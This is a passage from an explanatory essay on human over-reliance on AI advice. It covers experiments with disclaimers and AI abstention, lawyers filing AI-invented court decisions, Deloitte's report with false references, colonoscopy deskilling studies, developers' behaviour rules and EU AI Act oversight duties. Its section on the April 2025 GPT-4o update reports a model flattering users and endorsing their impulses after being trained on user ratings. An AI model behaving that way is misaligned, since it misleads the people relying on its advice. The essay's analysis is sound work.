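People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs, although the drop for the disclaimer was only borderline significant. Only the disclaimer reliably improved the ratio. People also followed right advice less often with highlighted words and implicit answers, though these drops could be due to chance.

The ratio can also make a design look better than it is, because it tends to rise when people accept less advice, whether right or wrong. Rejection rates show the effect more clearly. People who saw highlighted words rejected 62% of the wrong advice and 48% of the right advice, while people who saw the advice alone rejected 44% and 34%. Both groups rejected wrong advice about 1.3 times as often as right advice. By this measure, highlighting made people reject more advice without making them more selective.

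None of the designs reliably improved people's final LSAT scores. Across all four groups, 36.0% of first answers and 46.1% of final answers were right. If everyone had chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's, 62.1% would have been right.

#### The jars

For the jars, none of the designs reliably improved the ratio. Bo and colleagues counted reliance in three ways, which differed in how far people had to move toward the advice. The table uses the most sensitive one, which counts any real movement.

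| Design | Moved toward helpful advice | Moved toward unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted words | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 67% | 57% |

The implicit answer had the largest effect, but people used less of both the helpful and the unhelpful advice. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in full, relative to the time spent on their first answer. Some probably decided that the missing sum wasn't worth doing, a problem that also arises with partial explanations.

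#### Why the disclaimer's success is uncertain

The disclaimer's success on the LSAT questions may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio under advice alone with the ratio under another design 12 times (counting the three measures for the jars separately), and only this comparison was statistically significant. At the usual 5% threshold, one significant result in 12 would not be surprising even if none of the designs worked.

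There may also be a real difference between the tasks. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so participants could follow the disclaimer's suggestion only by rereading the advice or thinking again. This can expose a gap in a logical argument, but it helps less with counting hidden chickpeas.

Each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that never changes. Participants also answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the designs may work differently in ordinary use.

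Highlighting probably failed because it marked words the model found improbable, which are not necessarily wrong. If the model gives "paid" and "settled" similar probabilities, the clerk may see a highlighted word that she has no reason to doubt. A false account number would stay unmarked if the model gave it a high probability. Participants received no explanation of how the program chose the words, and they rated the advice with highlighting as less accurate and less helpful than the advice alone.

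Participants' own confidence was no better as a guide. On the LSAT questions, it rose more when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly. The disclaimer group did better in one respect, because those who followed the AI gained less confidence when its advice was wrong than when it was right.

### Declining to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it is unsure avoids misleading people, but leaves them to decide those cases alone. The assistant in the earlier example is wrong on 50 of 1,000 emails, and 30 of those errors are among the 100 emails it can flag as uncertain. If it declines to label those 100, the other 900 contain only 20 errors, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%.

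The clerk now has to judge the 100 flagged emails herself. The assistant would have been right on 70 of them, so if she gets 60 right, she makes ten more mistakes than if she had accepted its labels. Declining to label these emails improves the assistant's record, but in that case it makes her decisions worse. If the assistant instead showed her its labels with a calibrated statement of doubt, she could still use the 70 correct ones.

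An AI that sometimes declines to give advice may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, analysed the decisions of 455 people on eight personal finance problems, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice on every problem. The other group received it on six, after reading that the AI would give advice when it judged its input would help. In reality, the program displayed "No advice available" for two of the middle four problems, chosen at random.

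Both groups received advice on the last two problems, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated expertise | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's occasional silence made people who considered themselves financial experts more willing to take its advice. Everyone else accepted it slightly less, but this could be due to chance. The effect depended on how expert people thought they were, but Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that it depended on how well people answered before seeing the advice.

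The AI's silence seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted its advice. The researchers split each person's problems at the first one where the AI withheld advice or, in the group that always received advice, at the first one where a recommendation replaced the silence. When their first answer was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time before the split and 41.4% after it. Among experts who experienced the silence, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%.

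Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But the researchers estimate that this reduction in effort accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase in acceptance, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

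Constant advice may have irritated the experts. On the two occasions when the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended a particular good option to the other, even when people had already chosen an equally good one. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether the experts reacted against such disagreements and found no evidence of it.

All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it more often could only improve people's choices or leave them equally good. In real use, even an AI that withholds some answers will give some wrong ones. If the clerk is an experienced bookkeeper who starts to trust the assistant because it sometimes declines to answer, she may accept more of both its 880 right labels and its 20 wrong ones.

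## Advice in everyday use: recorded failures, developers' rules and the law

Researchers running an experiment know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people accept it. In everyday use, an accepted error is found only if somebody checks the advice later. Many of the recorded cases come from courts, because judges and opposing lawyers have reason to look up the decisions a lawyer cites.

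### Invented court decisions

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with convincing names and dates, or attribute false quotations to real decisions. Anyone with access to a legal database can usually identify an invented decision within minutes, so by the cost-benefit rule a lawyer should always look up the decisions a model cites.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a New York judge decided in June 2023, two lawyers opposed an airline's motion to dismiss a personal injury claim. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, they had limited access to federal decisions and used ChatGPT for their research. At least six of the decisions they cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented.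 The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the mistake instead of correcting it.

The lawyers could not confirm that a decision existed by asking ChatGPT for its text, because ChatGPT had also supplied the decision. They needed to check a source that would not repeat the error.

According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake after a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief he had written with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. He asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misleading, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The clerk's discovery should have made the lawyer think other errors were more likely, but he seems to have assumed that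 the problem was solved.

#### Why the cases give no error rate

Charlotin, who tracks AI hallucinations in legal filings, had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represent themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

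His database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the true number is probably higher. Courts miss many invented citations, judges don't mention all those they spot, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases that researchers search.

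The 376 third-quarter cases in Charlotin's database would represent 3,760 bad filings if one in ten ends up there, or 37,600 if one in a hundred does. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't calculate how often reliance on AI leads to a false citation.

The decline doesn't show that lawyers check more, either, because the numbers would also fall if models invented fewer court decisions. Meanwhile, lawyers could be citing more real decisions that don't support their arguments, an error that is harder to spot than citing a decision that doesn't exist.

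Specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before they answer, also make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33%. These rates describe the tools' answers, and lawyers may catch many of the errors before they file anything.

### A consultancy report with invented references

In December 2024, the Australian government hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the country's system for penalising jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. CFO Dive reported that the contract was originally worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August, a journalist sent the government a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in the report.

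The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released its correspondence about the report. According to the journalist's enquiry, Deloitte had attributed two nonexistent works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. It had also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a recommendation about the system's architecture, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

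Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and it confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte acknowledged that it had not followed its own policy on telling the client about AI use. The department therefore had no particular reason to check the citations. Deloitte's reviewers were better placed to catch the errors, and Deloitte (2025) accepted in its apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

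The firm refunded just over 97,000 dollars, about 22% of the contract's original value. It also removed invented quotations attributed to a federal judge, as Fortune (2025) reports, but it stood by all its findings. The findings may well be correct, since most of the errors were in the references. Even so, the false references never supported the findings, and readers who took those references as a sign of careful research were misled.

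### What users do in ordinary conversations

A broad sample of conversations gives a better idea of how often people accept AI advice uncritically, because it includes conversations in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic published two analyses of such samples in early 2026.

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude for signs of careful use. When Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document or a program, users gave fuller instructions but examined the result less critically. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely than other users to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check a fact and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

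These differences are small, and they may arise because people check the work outside the chat, where the analysis would miss it. Someone who asks for a program can test it by running it, and someone who asks for a report may check it after closing the chat. Still, a polished draft probably needs more scrutiny than a short answer because it contains more statements that could be wrong.

The other analysis, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers about 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace her values with Claude's, or lead her to act against her own values. In an example of the last, a user asks what to write to her partner and sends Claude's message word for word, though it isn't what she would have wanted to say.

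| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user's beliefs | about 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Her value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Her actions | about 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

Severe cases are therefore rare, but an assistant with millions of users will still produce many of them. The rates measure the potential for harm, as judged by an AI model that classified the conversations. Most transcripts don't show what the user did next. The rates are also a poor measure of ordinary over-reliance, such as accepting a wrong answer about an invoice, which can happen without distorting the user's values.

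### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Analyses of single conversations can't show whether people lose skill after months of relying on AI. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Some clinics use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

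Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

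| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points. The fall is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 10.5 points). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

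The bottom row of the table makes the result harder to interpret. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier (28.4%). They may have become less attentive, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference could also be due to chance.

Changes other than the introduction of AI may have contributed to the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long they spent looking. The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial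 rates were partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible cause. A comparison group of clinics that never introduced the AI would have helped to rule out several of these explanations.

The cause might also be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, Romańczyk said the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without AI or did the examination differently.

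#### A trial that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

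| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed reliably from its starting rate, so the trial found no sign that the doctors had gained or lost skill.

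But the two results are compatible. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may fade once doctors stop using the AI. This would reassure clinics that remove the AI, but most clinics that buy such a system intend to keep it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real decline. The less experienced doctors started the last phase with many more months of practice, which may have hidden a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. That would lower the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop almost as large as the one in Poland.

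### How reliance can weaken the ability to check

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey in which 70% of American nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry isn't evidence that skills are being lost, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe a plausible loop in which people who let AI do their thinking lose skill and motivation, which makes them worse at judging when to trust it, so they depend on it more.

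The override condition shows why the loop could be hard to notice. Suppose a bookkeeper receives 100 recommendations, 95 of them right. At first she rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 2% of the right ones. She corrects 3 errors and introduces 1.9 new ones, so her checking adds about one correct decision.

After a year of mostly accepting the advice, she is out of practice and rejects only 30% of the wrong recommendations. She now corrects 1.5 errors but still changes 1.9 right answers to wrong ones, so her checking slightly increases the number of errors. If she or her employer looks at these results, it seems sensible for her to stop checking. But then she gets no practice, and nobody at the firm can catch the other five errors.

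Whether losing a skill matters depends on the skill and the machine. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter, who heads a department of medicine in San Francisco, asks whether the loss is important, since new technology often makes old skills obsolete. The London gastroenterologist Omer Ahmad answers that AI needs long-term human supervision, because the world changes after developers train a system and its performance may get worse.

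Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between relying on calculators and relying on language models. Losing speed at mental arithmetic does little harm because calculators are highly reliable and arithmetic is a narrow skill. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for reasoning, writing and judgement, skills they also need to evaluate the model's answers.

How people use the AI probably matters too. Centrum.cz describes a January 2026 Anthropic study of 52 software developers, which found that those who simply used the AI's code understood it less well than those who worked without AI. Developers who asked the AI follow-up questions or asked it to explain did better. An employer could also break the loop by having staff do some cases without AI, much as pilots get special training to keep up their flying skills despite autopilot. For the bookkeeper, handling five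 emails a day without AI might be enough to show whether she is getting worse at spotting errors.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. The behavior both companies describe includes much of what a careful user would want from an adviser.

In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users without flattering or always agreeing with them. The facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question or what opinion she states. A model should express uncertainty when it might be wrong. If a request seems to conflict with what the user is trying to achieve, the model should point this out but leave the decision to her.

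In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should state its confidence accurately, disagree with experts when it has good reason, and avoid flattery. It should also support independent thinking, because it talks with so many people that it could greatly influence what they believe.

Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. A clerk who asks for a spreadsheet formula may not want to learn how to write one, but if she has said that she is training to be an accountant, Claude should help her learn. This distinction is sensible, but Claude can apply it only if it knows what she wants, and people seldom explain their long-term goals when they ask for a formula.

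Such rules also cannot prevent all honest mistakes. If a model follows every rule but confidently tells the clerk that a forged invoice is genuine, she has as much reason to check as before and is just as tempted not to.

#### Whether the models comply

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in their developers' published rules. One AI model wrote prompts to test each statement, and others judged the answers. Compliance differed between developers by up to 20 percentage points. Each developer's own models were among the judges, so the results show that some models did not meet their own developers' standards.

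Results on how well newer models follow the rules against flattery vary with how researchers measure it. These tests also assess only the model's answers. To find out whether a model supports independent thinking, researchers would have to track over time whether its users still question advice and can manage without it.

### The commercial pull towards agreement

Developers have a financial reason to break their own rules, because people like being agreed with. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to a model that took their side. Sharma and colleagues found that, in real use, people gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions.

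Such ratings can affect a product, as OpenAI showed in April 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. Some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

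OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy at the time. The rule failed because the company measured whether users were pleased but did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. A written rule is therefore more likely to affect the product if the developer measures compliance and is willing to delay a release when a model breaks the rule.

People can also follow a chatbot's agreeable answer even when a human adviser disagrees. The lawyer Bryan Rotella, in the Washington Examiner's *Your AI sycophant will see you now*, describes the head of a gaming company who wanted to avoid paying more than $250 million to a studio he had acquired. His lawyers warned him that his plan would lead to lawsuits. He followed a chatbot's step-by-step instructions instead, and a Delaware court ruled that he had breached the contract.

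Rotella thinks Congress should make AI companies' legal protection depend on a prominent notice that the product is not a licensed professional. He argues that the usual warning that AI can make mistakes protects the developer more than the user. His notice would tell people what kind of adviser they are dealing with, but general warnings have done little in experiments.

A developer that makes users think first may also lose them, even if their decisions improve, because they notice the delay every time but almost never notice the mistakes they avoid. Employers may be better customers for these designs, since they suffer the consequences of their employees' errors.

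### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act directly addresses over-reliance on "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. It would cover an AI system that a benefits official uses to assess claims, but normally not a general chatbot that a clerk asks about an invoice.

The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to

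- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

If a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

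These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

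Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. An official may know that people over-rely on machines and still not know which of today's recommendations is wrong. The requirement that she be able to override the output is a stronger safeguard, because some systems make overriding difficult. But the article doesn't set a standard for how many errors she should catch, and a supplier could meet the override requirement by providing a button, even if users never have good reason to press it.

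### Responsibility without the means to check

Critics object that human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. A formal review then makes a faulty system look safe, and when the system harms someone, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who approved the result.

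Suppose a benefits official has to approve 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day. That gives her four minutes for each, but a proper check takes 20 minutes. She can check 24 if she spends no time on the other 96. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, six of the 120 contain errors. If she chooses the 24 at random, she will check about one of those six and sign the other five without examining them.

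Her signature makes her responsible for all six. Even if she has the training, authority and override button that Europe's rules require, she may not have the 32 extra hours needed to check every claim that day. If the system gave calibrated confidence, she could choose the riskiest claims to check, but her employer would still be asking her to vouch for claims she hadn't read.

A rule that Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine approved in February 2026 leaves the final decision to doctors and forbids punishing them for rejecting an algorithm's recommendation. It also forbids hospitals from setting targets that override clinical judgement. This removes part of the double bind that Woods described.

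GZH's *A mão que sabia ver e desaprendeu* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column, points out that the rule gives doctors the right to disagree but not the competence, which they acquire through the practice that the AI is designed to spare them. The rule also doesn't necessarily protect a doctor who accepts bad advice. If she can no longer recognise it, she is responsible for an error she had little chance of catching.

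The objection is strongest against reviews that are only a formality. It is weaker when the reviewer has enough time and has information the system lacks, as when an official remembers that an employer pays part of its wages in food. Green would require an agency to show that its oversight works before relying on it. The agency could plant known errors among the official's claims and count how many she catches in an ordinary day. If she catches one in six, the agency should give her fewer claims or better information, and take responsibility for the errors she still misses.
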